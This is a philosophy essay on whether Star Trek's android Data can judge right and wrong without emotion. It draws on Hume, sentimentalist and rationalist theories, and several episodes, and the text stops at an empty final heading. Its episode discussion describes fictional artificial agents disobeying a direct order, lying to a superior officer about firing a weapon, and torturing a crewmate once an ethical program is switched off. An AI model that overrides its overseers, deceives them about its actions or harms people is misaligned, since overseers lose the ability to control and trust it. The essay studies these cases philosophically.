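# Moral Judgment Without Emotion: The Case of Star Trek's Data

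## What is meant by emotion and by moral judgment

Data, an android in the television series *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is second officer of the starship Enterprise. Kilpatrick (2023), in *Only philosophy can beat AI*, describes him as self-aware and sapient but unable to feel emotion as his human colleagues do. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how far moral judgment depends on emotion. Data is a convenient test case because he seems to have most of the other abilities a moral judge would want. He perceives, remembers, reasons, and talks about right and wrong.

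If Data says that killing a prisoner would be wrong, he may have considered the killing and believe it is wrong, or he may only be reporting a rule, as a clerk can read out a regulation without having an opinion on it. His "ethical subroutines", programs that *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* treats as a machine analogue of conscience, lend some support to the second reading, but the origin of a rule does not settle whether he now believes it. Children get most of their moral rules from their parents, and nobody concludes that adults only recite them. The question is what state of mind Data is in when he speaks, and whether a mind without emotion can be in the state that moral judgment requires.

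### Emotion, feeling and desire

A woman comes back to her bicycle and finds a stranger sawing through the lock. She gets angry. She quickly evaluates what he is doing as an offence against her, which is called an appraisal. Her heart pounds and her muscles tighten. Her attention fixes on the stranger, and she has an urge to shout or to grab the saw. The anger also feels hot and unpleasant to her. Deonna, Tappolet and Teroni analyse an outburst of anger over a joke at a friend's expense in much the same way in *Emotion, Philosophical Issues about*. In humans, an emotion such as anger, guilt or compassion usually combines all of these elements.

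Deonna and colleagues note that most philosophers reserve the word "emotion" for an episode that starts, swells and fades. Someone can be "angry with his father" for years, even while asleep, but that is a disposition to have such episodes. Emotions also have objects. A woman may be angry at a thief, whereas a grumpy person need not be grumpy about anything in particular. Each type of emotion seems to evaluate its object in its own way, fear as dangerous and anger as offensive. This is a large part of why people connect emotion with moral judgment, since anger at a theft already resembles a verdict on it.

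The feeling is the conscious experience of the state, such as what it is like to be angry. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) contrasts it with access consciousness, which a mental state has when memory, reasoning and other mental systems can use its contents. The standard illustration of the difference is the philosophical zombie, an imaginary duplicate of a human that functions exactly as a human does but experiences nothing, so it screams and pulls its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain.

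Some psychologists think a person can have an emotion without feeling it, so the bicycle's owner could be angry without feeling angry. They point to cases where behaviour or physiology indicates an emotion but nothing suggests that the subject feels one. Few philosophers agree, though most accept that a person can be afraid without noticing it. We can avoid this dispute by speaking of a functional emotion, which is a state that affects attention, priorities and action as an emotion does, whether or not its owner feels anything. A machine that dropped its other tasks on seeing the theft, watched the thief and moved to stop him might have functional anger, and we can leave open whether that is real anger.

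Desire is distinct from both. An hour after the theft, the owner is calm, but she fills in a police form because she wants her bicycle back. A desire is a state that moves an agent to bring something about, and Semler follows the common Humean account in identifying desires by that role and not by any accompanying feeling. Her example is a teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard, which need not feel like anything. She repeats a standard objection to theories that tie desire to pleasure, which is that if getting what one wants causes pleasure, the pleasure is a different thing from the wanting. This objection is a little hasty, since a pleasure theorist could point to the pleasure of imagining the outcome beforehand. Still, the functional account fits both examples well.

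A moral judgment and a felt emotion can each occur without the other. A woman may read about a bicycle theft from a century ago and think it wrong without feeling angry, and she may be furious with a lock that sticks without thinking that the lock has done wrong. Someone who holds that moral judgment depends on emotion will answer that she would get angry if she dwelt on the old theft or saw it happen. For this reason, serious versions of the view usually include dispositions to feel an emotion as well as episodes of feeling it.

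### Judging, speaking, acting and answering for it

A moral judgment is the mental state of holding that something is right, wrong, good or bad, which is different from uttering a moral sentence. Philosophers call some utterances moral judgments in "inverted commas", which Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, explains as paying lip service to what other people say about morality. For example, a historian can write that a surrender was shameful and mean only that the officers of the day thought so. People also make moral judgments that they never voice. This makes moral judgments hard to study, because experimenters can mostly record only what subjects say. The same difficulty arises with Data, because his sentence about the prisoner would sound the same whether or not he held the judgment.

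Making a moral judgment also differs from acting well. Eggers objects that some well-known studies of brain-damaged patients treat bad decisions as evidence of missing judgments. A person can think an act wrong and do it anyway, unless moral judgments always supply a motive strong enough to override every other, which hardly anybody believes. The weaker view that they always supply some motive, called motivational internalism, has many defenders. A person can also do the right thing for a reason unrelated to morality, as when a guard spares a prisoner because he has run out of bullets. Semler's *Moral Agents Unlike Us* draws a related distinction between acting from morality and acting merely in accordance with it.

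Moral responsibility requires more than moral judgment. Semler shows that writers use "moral agency" to mean different things: being subject to obligations, being open to praise and blame, acting competently in moral matters, or being answerable to others. She reserves the term for a being that acts on moral reasons and can bear responsibility for the result, which requires moral concepts, intentional action and control over decisions. If an override in Data's programming forced him to pull the trigger, it would be unfair to blame him, but he could still judge that the shot was wrong.

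### What "needing" emotion can mean

The claim that moral judgment needs emotion runs together several kinds of dependence.

Emotion might cause a moral judgment. For example, someone might think it wrong for a guard to shoot a bound man because the thought horrifies her. But as Eggers stresses, a cause is distinct from its effect. Fear can raise a traveller's estimate of the chance of a plane crash, but the estimate is still a belief.

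Emotion might instead be needed to learn the concept of wrongness. Perhaps nobody acquires it without having felt distress at another's pain or guilt at having caused it, even if an adult can later apply the concept without feeling anything. Kauppinen (2012) says in *Sentimentalism* that emotions might be necessary for individual moral judgments or only for the capacity to make them. Semler suggests that examples or explicit definitions could teach the concept to a being without emotions, but she does not claim that anyone has shown this to work.

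The stronger, constitutive claim is that a moral judgment consists, at least partly, of an emotion or a disposition to have one. The philosopher Jesse Prinz is its best-known living defender. On his view, disapproving of the shooting consists in an emotion such as anger or guilt, rather than following from it.

Finally, emotion might justify a moral judgment. Deonna and colleagues ask whether anger at a joke gives the angry person a reason to think the joke offensive. If emotions are the only ultimate source of such reasons, a being without emotions might form moral beliefs but have no grounds of its own for them.

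Some of these claims pose a more serious challenge to Data's capacity for moral judgment than others. If emotion only causes moral judgments in people, something else might cause them in him. If people need emotion only to learn moral judgment, he might learn it through a different kind of training or upbringing. If he lacks only the justification that emotion provides, he could still make moral judgments but would be badly placed to know whether they were right. The constitutive claim is the most serious challenge because it leaves no room for a substitute that is not itself an emotion.

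### Human judges and any possible judge

Even if every human being needed emotion for moral judgment, that would not settle whether Data does. A human needs a beating heart to do long division, yet a pocket calculator divides without one. Prinz and Hanno Sauer, the two philosophers whom Eggers criticises, use "necessary" for psychological regularities with no known exceptions. Such a regularity covers the creatures in which researchers found it, and one can always conceive of the same event coming about in another way. Semler similarly argues that although people often feel the pull of a moral reason, it would be a mistake to conclude that reasoning requires this feeling.

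The claim that would count against Data is that no possible judge could judge an act wrong without emotion. Some philosophers make this claim. Kauppinen describes explanatory sentimentalists, who trace moral judgments to emotions, as holding that pure reason is necessarily insufficient for moral judgment.

A single person who clearly judged an act wrong without any emotion, even in the background, would refute this universal claim. Supporting it is harder. If people who lose their emotions also lose their moral judgment, the best explanation might be that moral judgments consist of emotions, which is roughly how Prinz reasons. Eggers replies that more modest explanations are available. For instance, applying rules against harm requires understanding what hurts other people, so any reasonable rationalist would expect someone with severe emotional damage to apply them oddly.

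Even if human moral judgments consist of emotions, Data might still make moral judgments without them. A human heart is made of muscle and an artificial heart is not, but both are hearts because they pump blood. To exclude Data, the constitutive claim has to be about what makes anything a moral judgment, not only about what human moral judgments are made of.

### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Sentimentalism is the family of views on which emotions or desires are basic to moral judgment, moral facts or moral knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) distinguishes four forms, and a philosopher can hold one without the others. Explanatory sentimentalists say that emotions fundamentally explain why people judge that the prisoner's killing is wrong. Judgment sentimentalists say that this judgment consists at least partly of an emotion or a similar state,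 or is a judgment about such states. Metaphysical sentimentalists say that the killing's wrongness has to do with the responses it causes or merits. Epistemic sentimentalists say that suitable emotional responses play a central part in justifying or understanding the judgment.

Metaphysical sentimentalism need not exclude Data from moral judgment. If wrongness were a tendency to outrage impartial onlookers, he could discover which acts have it without being outraged, as a teetotaller can find out which whiskies drinkers prize. "Sentiment" can also mean more than emotion in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts desires and plans as sentiments, and Eggers extends "emotion" in the same way. An argument for sentimentalism in this wide sense might therefore show only that a moral judge needs desires or plans, which an android may have.

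Philosophers also disagree about how to classify the view that a moral judgment is a belief about emotions, such as the belief that anger at the killing would be justified. The encyclopedia classifies it as judgment sentimentalism. Eggers classifies it as rationalism, arguing that the eighteenth-century dispute was over what kind of mental state a moral judgment is, and that on this view it is a belief. Under either label, the view would support the claim that Data can make moral judgments, because a being without feelings can presumably have beliefs about feelings.

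Rationalism is the view that moral judgment comes from reasoning and does not need emotion to count as moral judgment. Its eighteenth-century defenders, among them Samuel Clarke and Richard Price, likened moral thinking to arithmetic or to sight, and granted that feelings accompany it. Kantians add a procedure for testing the maxim behind an act, which specifies the act and its purpose. The act is wrong if not everyone could adopt the maxim without practical contradiction. Prinz objects that a world in which everybody kicks children on sight contains no contradiction. A more recent rationalist, Joshua May, argues from psychology that people rapidly and often unconsciously infer verdicts from general principles about intention, force and outcome. He also points out that emotions unrelated to the act, such as disgust at a foul smell, shift moral judgments very little. Kauppinen (2019), in *What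 is sentimentalism?*, accepts much of this criticism but finds it compatible with many of the philosophical sentimentalists' key arguments. The emotion that interests these sentimentalists is a response to the act itself. People might reason their way to all the facts about a killing and still need that response to judge it wrong.

### Hume's two claims

David Hume, the Scottish philosopher modern sentimentalists mostly draw on, held that moral distinctions come from the approval and disapproval people feel when they contemplate an action or a character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports heated debate about exactly what he meant. His case against the rationalists rests on two claims, and one could be true even if the other is false.

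One claim is that reason alone does not motivate anyone to act. From this, Hume concludes in *Of Virtue and Vice in general* that moral opinions, which do influence what people do, cannot be conclusions of reason. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or works out causes and effects. Learning that a lever opens a cell door will not lead someone to pull it if they do not care whether the door opens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Rationalist Arguments* objects that reasoning is a process and a judgment is a state, and a process that does not itself motivate might still produce a state that does. Hume's argument needs the assumption that this cannot happen, which he does not defend.

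Hume's other claim is that reason alone cannot tell right from wrong, which could be true even if reason could move people. If reason discovered wrongness, wrongness would have to be either a relation between ideas or a matter of fact that reason can infer. To argue that it is not a relation, Hume describes a sapling that grows up beneath its parent oak, overtops it and kills it. He says the relations are the same as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. An obvious objection is that the sapling did not choose to kill. Hume answers that choice is only a different cause of the same relations, which many readers will find too easy. To argue that wrongness is not a matter of fact that reason can infer, he uses the example of wilful murder. You can examine the murder from every side and find motives, intentions and thoughts, but "the vice entirely escapes you, as long as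 you consider the object". You find it only when you look into yourself and find disapproval. He concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of".

A rationalist can deny that Hume's two kinds of reasoning are the only ones. Kantians propose a third kind, practical reasoning about what to do, which they think both motivates people and produces moral judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they must then explain why this process counts as reasoning and how it reaches definite conclusions about ends.

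Hume's argument may also leave room for an android to gain moral knowledge. On his account, when you call an action vicious, you mean that "from the constitution of your nature" you feel blame when you contemplate it. It is a fact about the world that humans have such a constitution. The same encyclopedia article observes that nothing in Hume's reasoning prevents reason from discovering that a kind of act tends to arouse this feeling, and that such a discovery might be a source of moral knowledge. An observer who felt nothing could make the discovery by studying how people respond to the killing of prisoners. Hume's argument does not settle whether the observer would then judge the killing wrong or would only know how humans judge it.

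## Data's moral conduct in Star Trek and what a fictional case can show

Data sometimes has to decide what is right in *Star Trek* without orders to follow. His choices in those situations are the best evidence of whether he judges for himself or only knows how humans judge. The famous courtroom episode, "The Measure of a Man", which first aired in February 1989 (DeCandido, 2011), provides little of this evidence. Starfleet, the service Data belongs to, claims him as its property, and he wins the hearing. Kunnari (2020) interprets the result as full moral status and the legal right to determine his own life. But the hearing is about how other people may treat him, and he could have won it without ever having judged an act to be wrong.

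### Disobeying an order, aiming at a murderer

In "The Quality of Life", an engineer named Farallon has built small repair robots called exocomps. One of them refuses to go back into a tunnel seconds before an explosion there that would have destroyed it. Farallon thinks it has malfunctioned. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, Data finds that the exocomp burned out the circuit she used to command it, then repaired the circuit two hours later, when it was out of danger. He suspects that exocomps are alive. The crew test this by faking an emergency around one of them, and it fails to flee. Data keeps repeating the test, and on the thirty-fifth repetition he discovers that the exocomp had recognised the alarm as false and made a tool to switch it off.

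Then radiation traps Captain Picard and the chief engineer, Data's friend La Forge, on a mining station. Riker, the first officer, approves a plan to disconnect the circuits that would let the exocomps refuse and beam them over as bombs. Data locks the transporter and refuses Riker's order to release it, even at the risk of a court martial. He argues that sacrificing one life form for another is unjustified. He offers to go himself, which would kill him, and points out that he, unlike the exocomps, can choose to take that risk. According to TrekCore's *The Quality of Life*, Riker persuades him to let the exocomps choose. They come up with their own plan, which saves both men, but one exocomp is lost.

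It is hard to explain this as Data reciting a rule. Nobody has given him a rule about exocomps, his commanding officer disagrees with him, and two of his closest colleagues may die if he gets his way. He accepts that he, an artificial being, is alive and has a right to live, and he applies the same reasoning to machines that other people regard as tools. He may only be combining a general rule against sacrificing lives with a finding that exocomps are alive, but Joshua May thinks humans reach many of their verdicts in the same way, and nobody would call those verdicts recitation.

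In "The Most Toys", a trader named Kivas Fajo fakes Data's death and adds him to a private collection of rare objects. According to Memory Alpha's *The Most Toys*, Fajo sheds a tear over an invented childhood on the streets, and Data answers that a hard youth does not excuse crime. Data also tells him that his design includes a fundamental respect for life and a strong inhibition against harming living beings, although his programming allows deadly force in defence. Fajo then threatens to shoot his own assistant, Varria, unless Data sits in a display chair, and Data complies. Later Varria helps Data to escape, and Fajo kills her with a weapon that destroys its victims painfully from the inside.

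Data picks up a similar weapon and points it at Fajo, who is not worried. In the dialogue that Doux Reviews (2015) reproduces, Fajo reasons that Data cannot harm him because Data respects all living beings and Fajo is one. He threatens to kill someone else unless Data goes back to his chair, and adds that Data might be able to fire if only he could feel rage over Varria's death. Data says, "I cannot permit this to continue." At that moment the Enterprise beams him aboard, and the transporter chief detects that the weapon is discharging. When Riker asks about it, Data suggests that something may have occurred during transport.

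Data's words suggest that he would shoot Fajo for the kind of reasons people regularly give for killing in defence of others: Fajo has killed once, has promised to kill again and refuses to surrender. This is a simpler explanation than Fajo's, which assumes that a principle can hold Data back but only an emotion could make him shoot. But viewers never see Data fire. Shari Goodhartz, who wrote the episode, and Brent Spiner, who plays Data, both thought that he fired deliberately, while the producers wanted to keep it ambiguous. Data's reply to Riker looks like a lie, and someone who lies about a shooting usually doubts that others would accept his reasons for it. The episode is therefore good evidence that Data condemns Fajo, but weaker evidence of what he thought he was entitled to do.

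### What happens when Data gets emotions

In the two-part story "Descent", from 1993, Data feels what *A Look Back at 'Descent'* calls his first emotion. His brother Lore, an android with emotions, has taken command of some Borg, a species of part-machine soldiers. Lore transmits anger and hatred to Data and disables his ethical program. Data kills a Borg in a rage and finds that it feels good. He then decides he would kill La Forge to have the feeling again, which disturbed a reviewer for TrekToday. In the second part, Data straps La Forge to a table, numbs his pain receptors and puts probes into his brain as an experiment. Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012) gives La Forge's chance of survival as 60 per cent.

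Lore both switched off Data's ethical program and transmitted hatred to him, so Data's conduct under Lore doesn't show that a lack of emotion had kept him decent. The rest of the plot partly separates the two changes. Picard and the other prisoners restart the ethical program while Lore is still transmitting, and Data now feels conflicted about hurting his friends. In TrekCore's synopsis of *Descent, Part II*, he begs Lore for more emotion like an addict, and Lore floods him with it. He still tells Picard that the experiments serve a greater good, but when Lore orders him to kill Picard, he refuses because it would be wrong. Within the story, then, hatred does not make Data a murderer as long as the program is running. Nobody switches off the program without also adding hatred, so viewers never learn whether the program alone had kept him decent.

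It is also unclear what the program does. Victor Grech, Mariella Scerri and David Zammit write in *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* that without his ethical subroutines Data no longer cared whether he hurt La Forge, and also that he lost the ability to judge right and wrong. Those are different losses. A torturer may know perfectly well that torture is wrong and not care, or he may see nothing wrong with it. Picard seems to have the second sort of loss in mind when he asks Data whether good and bad are not a function of his ethical program. Yet Data can remark, after killing the Borg, that it would be unethical to take pleasure in another being's death, which sounds like someone whose verdict is in place and whose emotions pull the other way. (That a signal can switch the program off at all is a problem for how firmly Data holds his commitments, whichever reading is right.)

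The film *Star Trek Generations* (1994) has a clearer example of someone failing to act on a moral judgment. Data has started using a chip that gives him emotions. When a scientist named Soran attacks La Forge, Data still thinks he ought to help but is too frightened to do so, and Soran takes La Forge away. Data later tells Picard that he wanted to save his friend, and he is so full of regret that he asks Picard to deactivate him.

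Neither story shows what emotion contributes to judgment in someone who has always had it. Data receives strong emotions suddenly, as an adult, and in "Descent" an enemy chooses them. A sentimentalist could say that humans learn over many years to be angry at the right things, and that we can infer little about that from a mind overwhelmed by somebody else's hatred.

### What the scripts leave unclear

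Data says that he has no feelings, and the other characters mostly believe him. When he visits Fajo in the brig and Fajo says that seeing him there must give Data great pleasure, Data replies, "I do not feel pleasure – I am only an android." A few scenes earlier, while the crew believes Data is dead, La Forge goes through Data's desk and finds his medals, a copy of *Hamlet* that Picard gave him and a hologram of Tasha Yar, a crewmate who died. Data would have no obvious reason to keep these things if he cared about nothing.

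In "Legacy" (1990), Tasha's sister asks Data about friendship. He explains that as his mental pathways grow accustomed to certain patterns of sensory input, he comes to anticipate them and even miss them when they are absent. He describes the effects of attachment without saying what it feels like. Elsewhere Data tells Picard that he "will always be grateful" to him for defending his rights in "The Measure of a Man", and gives this as part of his reason for defending the exocomps. At the end of "Descent" he is ready to destroy the emotion chip because he values La Forge's friendship too much to risk hurting him again. Throughout the series he also wants to be human, which suggests that he has preferences.

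Even people summarising the episodes struggle to describe Data without emotion words. The official synopsis on TrekCore's page for "The Quality of Life" describes him as "intrigued" by the exocomp, surprised when it repairs itself and "pleased" to have spoken up for it. This may just be loose writing, since there is no other easy way to describe someone who stops what he is doing to investigate a puzzle.

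If Data were a real officer, one could investigate whether he felt anything when Varria screamed by questioning him again, examining his brain, or waiting to see whether he grieved. But Data is fictional, and if the writers did not decide whether he felt anything, the story contains no fact about it. Philosophers who want to use him as an example therefore have to say whether they mean a Data who felt something or one who felt nothing.

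### Three versions of Data

One version, Data without feelings, has functional emotions and desires but experiences nothing. For this Data, Varria's death would change his priorities, hold his attention and make him more willing to use force. "Legacy" fits this version best, because in that episode missing someone means a change in what he expects and looks for. His gratitude to Picard also fits, since it lasts for years and affects whom he defends.

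The holographic doctor in *Star Trek: Voyager*, another artificial character, is an example of functional emotion. He can save only one of two dying patients, chooses the one who is his friend, and afterwards cannot stop going over the decision. His captain explains that a feedback loop has developed between his ethical and cognitive subroutines and makes him repeat the same thoughts, and she erases his memory of the event so that he can work. Whether or not he feels anything, the loop has many of the same effects on him that guilt has on people.

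Data without emotions lacks these states too, though he still has desires and plans. He wants Fajo to stop killing, works out that only force will achieve it, and aims the weapon much as he would close a leaking valve. Nothing about Varria's death holds his attention more than its bearing on that aim. This is roughly how Fajo portrays Data when taunting him, and how Data describes himself in the brig. Most of "The Quality of Life" also fits, including the thirty-five patient tests and the argument from his own case to that of the exocomps, but the gratitude does not. It is less clear how to classify his "strong inhibition" against harming others. Like compassion and guilt in humans, it makes certain acts hard to perform, but it need not direct his attention or rearrange his priorities as they do.

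A version of Data without desires would have beliefs and reasoning but no aims of his own. No episode shows such a Data, since on screen he wishes to leave Fajo's ship, to protect the exocomps and to become human. The Enterprise's computer comes closer. It recites Fajo's biography when Picard asks for it and stops when he has heard enough, and nothing suggests that it has a preference about what happens to Fajo. Philosophers still need this hypothetical version of Data because, on the Humean theory of motivation, a being without desires could never act on a moral judgment, even if it could make one.

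Data with the emotion chip, or under Lore's influence, is none of the three. He is useful only for comparison.

### Anger without feeling

The difference between lacking feelings and lacking emotions matters for Data only if an unfelt state can be an emotion or serve the same function as one. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) defends the stronger claim, that an unfelt state can be an emotion. He disputes what he calls the naïve argument, which holds that machines cannot have emotions because emotions are essentially tied to feelings and machines cannot feel. He challenges only the premise that emotions are essentially tied to feelings, and he does so for particular emotions, mainly anger, because he doubts that all emotions work alike.

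Vaidya argues that neither the feeling nor the bodily change is essential to anger, because people can regulate their emotions. The owner of the stolen bicycle might have trained herself to keep her pulse down and her mind cool whenever someone wrongs her. If she is still angry with the thief, her anger does not consist in a pounding heart or a hot feeling, and the obvious remaining candidate is her judgment that he wronged her. Vaidya thinks a machine with general intelligence could make that judgment even if it were entirely inorganic. He does not extend this to rage, which he takes to be essentially connected to a felt state. On his view, Fajo is right that Data cannot feel rage but wrong to assume that this means Data cannot be angry.

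The difficulty is that the well-trained owner may no longer be angry. Many people would say that she now only believes that the thief wronged her. Deonna and colleagues' point that most philosophers reserve "emotion" for episodes that swell and fade supports that answer. Vaidya's position also helps sentimentalists less than it may seem to. If Data counts as angry because he judges that Fajo did wrong, he must already be able to make that judgment, so his anger cannot be what enables him to make it.

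### Who has used Data, and for what

Writers have used Data to make several points, few of them about emotion and moral judgment. The best-known philosophical use is in Ned Block's 2002 paper on what he calls the harder problem of consciousness. According to *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Block calls Data a "superficial functional isomorph" of a human, meaning that he behaves much as people do although neither his physical make-up nor his inner control mechanisms are like theirs. Humans usually judge whether another creature is conscious by how much it resembles them. Data resembles them only in behaviour, and Block worries that we have no conception of what would give us a rational ground for deciding whether he is conscious. If Block is right, no further episode could settle whether Data feels anything.

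Grech and his co-authors are mainly interested in safety, and treat Data and the holographic doctor as warnings about machines whose safeguards someone can remove. Vaidya mentions Data's emotion chip only to introduce his topic, alongside HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* who says he is afraid. Kunnari, writing about Lore, observes that Data blames the emotions Lore fed him for his own treatment of La Forge, yet holds Lore fully responsible, although Lore lives with those emotions all the time. After shooting Lore in self-defence and leaving him harmless, Data shuts him down and says he must be disassembled, which amounts to death for an android, even though Data had earlier risked a court martial to save three repair robots from much the same fate.

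Kunnari calls this a double standard, and it is one unless Lore's record of attempted mass murder justifies the different treatment. The inconsistency does not count against Data's being a moral judge, because people who make moral judgments are often inconsistent about their relatives. If anything, it is a reason to doubt that Data mechanically applies one rule to every case.

### What an invented mind can test

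Most viewers follow the plot of "The Quality of Life" without feeling that its writers have contradicted themselves, and they argue about whether Data was right. This is some evidence that the ordinary concept of moral judgment applies to a being without emotion. If the concept required the judge to have emotions, "Data judged the killing wrong, and he has no emotions" should sound like "he is a bachelor, and he has a wife", and to most viewers it does not. An invented case is useful here because the question is about what we would say, and real people who lack all emotion but are otherwise intact are hard to find.

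Viewers' acceptance that Data makes moral judgments is only limited evidence that such judgments are possible without emotion. Viewers may be applying the concept loosely, as people do when they say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold. A concept can also leave out something essential to the thing it picks out. Before anyone knew the chemistry of water, people could have enjoyed a story about water that contained no hydrogen, but there is no such water. Jesse Prinz could likewise say that people can tell stories about moral judgment without emotion because they had not yet discovered that moral judgments consist of emotions. Answering him would require an argument that moral judgment is less like water than like a heart, which can be artificial, and the story of Data cannot settle that by itself.

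Data's case also cannot show that anyone could build such a mind. A screenwriter can give an android a sense of justice with one line of dialogue, just as a screenwriter can give a spaceship a faster-than-light engine. The series isn't evidence of how human minds work, either. Data turns cruel in "Descent" because its writers wanted him to, and the official site's retrospective says that Ronald D. Moore, who wrote the script of the first part, relished the chance to take him to a dark place. Grech and his co-authors therefore go too far when they cite the episode to support their claim that installing rigid ethical subroutines in real machines is "paramount". The claim may be true, but an event that a writer invented to end a season is not evidence for it.

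### Whether the writers smuggle emotion in

One objection to using Data as an example is that he seems to make moral judgments only because humans wrote and acted the part. Brent Spiner has a human face and human timing, so when Data pauses before answering Riker, viewers see a man with something on his conscience. The writers, who know moral judgment only from their own experience, give Data gratitude and keepsakes and then have him deny that he feels anything. On this view, viewers credit Data with moral judgments because they do not really believe that he has no emotions.

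The usual reply is to stipulate a different android, one who has no emotions, felt or functional, but reasons as Data does about the exocomps. We can then remove the details that suggest emotion and see whether the case depended on them. Without the gratitude, the argument about the exocomps is as good as it was: they protect themselves from destruction, they see through a fake alarm, Data accepts that an artificial being can be alive, and nobody has asked them whether they are willing to die. The case in "The Most Toys" is weaker without Varria's scream and Data's pause before he lies, because it is then harder to tell whether he condemned Fajo or merely calculated that shooting him would reduce the number of deaths.

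We can stipulate what the android believes about the facts, what he infers, what he does, and which functional states he lacks, and then ask whether this amounts to a moral judgment. Because that question is the point in dispute, we cannot stipulate that he judges the killing wrong.

The other limit concerns the plot more than the acting. Farallon had seen exocomps shut down before and each time had wiped them and started again. When Data hears La Forge say that this one seemed to know the tunnel would explode, it strikes him that this might matter morally. In a person, sympathy or unease might pick that detail out from hundreds of others, but in Data's case a writer picked it out for him. If something like emotion is what makes morally important facts stand out, then a mind that notices what matters without any functional emotions may be impossible, even if it is easy to write. A defender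 of an emotionless Data needs to explain what else could make him notice such facts. It might be a standing desire to find out whether anyone is being harmed, or a habit of checking each new case against old ones.

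## Understanding right and wrong without moral feelings

Data cannot judge that killing a prisoner is wrong unless he has the concept of wrongness. Michelle Montague, one of the few philosophers to have used him in an argument about value, doubts that he properly grasps any such concept. According to Blaiklock (2023), in *Emotional Experience, Imagination, and Our Understanding of Evaluative Concepts*, she allows that Data may know which things are good and which are bad, but says that he "cannot really know what value and disvalue are". Both could be true. A waiter can know from a list which bottles in a cellar are corked without any idea of what corked wine tastes like, and perhaps Data knows about value in the same way.

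### The colour analogy

Philosophers who share Montague's doubt often compare moral feeling with colour vision. Semler discusses a version by Raffaele Rodogno, who imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can tell a ripe tomato from a green one and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But Rodogno thinks she cannot grasp why some colours go with calm or tiredness, because that depends on how the colours look. He thinks the concept of wrongness is similar, because using it correctly requires skill in judging when emotions such as guilt are justified. This does not literally require feeling guilt, and a being that never felt it might acquire the skill. Rodogno offers the blind woman as a reason to think that the skill depends on the feeling.

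Semler answers that this standard for having a concept is too high. The blind woman misses some inferences about red, but it would be odd to say that she has no concept of red, and nobody grasps every aspect of any concept. Semler makes the same point about pain. A dentist treating a stranger's toothache thinks about the pain from the outside. A being that had never been in pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, that it changes how they act and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough to know what one owes to people who can suffer.

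She also argues that the missing inferences are within reach. The blind woman can read that blue calms people and learn which brain mechanisms explain it. She might even guess that red goes with anger, from what she knows about fire and blood. Data could likewise learn that a broken promise hurts more when it was made by a friend. This works well for connections that somebody has already recorded. To predict whether a well-meant joke at a funeral will wound the widow, Data must extrapolate from the records. A tactful stranger has to guess too, but she can check her guess by imagining how she would take the joke herself.

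Semler also replies that a philosophical zombie, which functions exactly like a human but feels nothing, would use the word "wrong" as humans do, so feelings cannot be necessary for using the concept correctly. This is persuasive if Data lacks only feelings, but not if he lacks emotions altogether. The zombie would still have states that function as guilt and anger, and these might keep its use of the concept in line with ours. Rodogno could drop the requirement that emotions be felt and keep the rest of his argument.

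Semler thinks that using moral words is not enough to show that someone has moral concepts. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary, and someone with moral concepts should be able to recombine them just as easily. They must at least be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones, which an authority could change. Data seems to pass this test in "The Quality of Life", where he treats sacrificing the exocomps as wrong regardless of Riker's orders.

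### Moral beliefs at second hand

Neil Sinhababu gives feelings a larger role in moral concepts than Semler does. In *Humean Nature*, which Koh (2019) explains and defends in *Feeling Good*, he claims that moral concepts apply to whatever accurate moral feelings represent. For example, the concept of badness applies to the states of affairs that accurate horror and sorrow represent. In *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, Sinhababu defines a wrong action as one that should displease every possible being capable of pleasure, displeasure and moral perception. Such beings should feel guilt if they did it and anger if somebody else did. A Data who feels nothing is not one of these beings, because he is incapable of pleasure and displeasure.

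Data may still be able to believe that an action is wrong. On Sinhababu's view, a moral judgment is a belief. Feelings normally cause this belief, as seeing green normally causes the belief that a lawn is green, but they are not part of it. Koh points out that blind people hold beliefs about colour that don't come from their own vision, often because somebody told them. In a footnote, Koh applies this to psychopaths, who might gain moral knowledge by deferring to people with moral feelings. Data could also defer to such people. He would lack what Koh calls a full experiential grasp of wrongness, much as someone who has never seen green lacks a full grasp of green, even if they know that green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres.

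Data can take moral views from other people and still hold them as his own. A blind man who says that the lawn is green relies on what others have told him, but he usually means that it is green, not just that people say so, and he will be annoyed to learn that his neighbours lied to him about it. Data is in the same position if he takes the crew's word that torture is wrong and then relies on it when he reasons about new cases.

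Sometimes deferring is the only decent course. Koons (2001), in *Emotions and Incommensurable Moral Concepts*, imagines that certain human actions make all nearby Martians run away screaming and kill themselves, and that no human can see what these actions have in common. If a Martian warns a human that he is about to do such a thing, the human ought to stop, even though he does not understand the warning. But deference is no help when the advisers disagree. Koons supposes that the Martians also tell him to kill his mother, for reasons he cannot follow. He can still argue with them, for instance by pointing out that his mother does not want to die. Data needs to be able to argue in the same way on the Enterprise, where Farallon regards the exocomps as tools and he does not.

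Sinhababu says that experience extends beyond one's own body through instruments and what others communicate, but someone still has to have the feelings. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* claims that introspection reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good, and that no other process is independently reliable in producing moral beliefs. A process can be reliable only because it depends on another reliable process. For example, a clock set by the church clock may keep excellent time, but its owner can't use it to find out whether the church clock is wrong. Similarly, Data's moral beliefs could be true and well founded, but he couldn't use them to check the beliefs of the people he got them from.

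(Sinhababu's own conclusion, that goodness simply is pleasure, would make Data's task easier than most theories do, because he could estimate other people's pleasure from their reports and their brains. Sinhababu reaches it by assuming that hope is accurate only about things that feel as hope does, as an accurate portrait looks like its sitter. That is a lot to assume. A father's hope that his daughter will survive an operation seems accurate enough if surviving is good for her, whatever it resembles.)

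### Applying the concept to new cases

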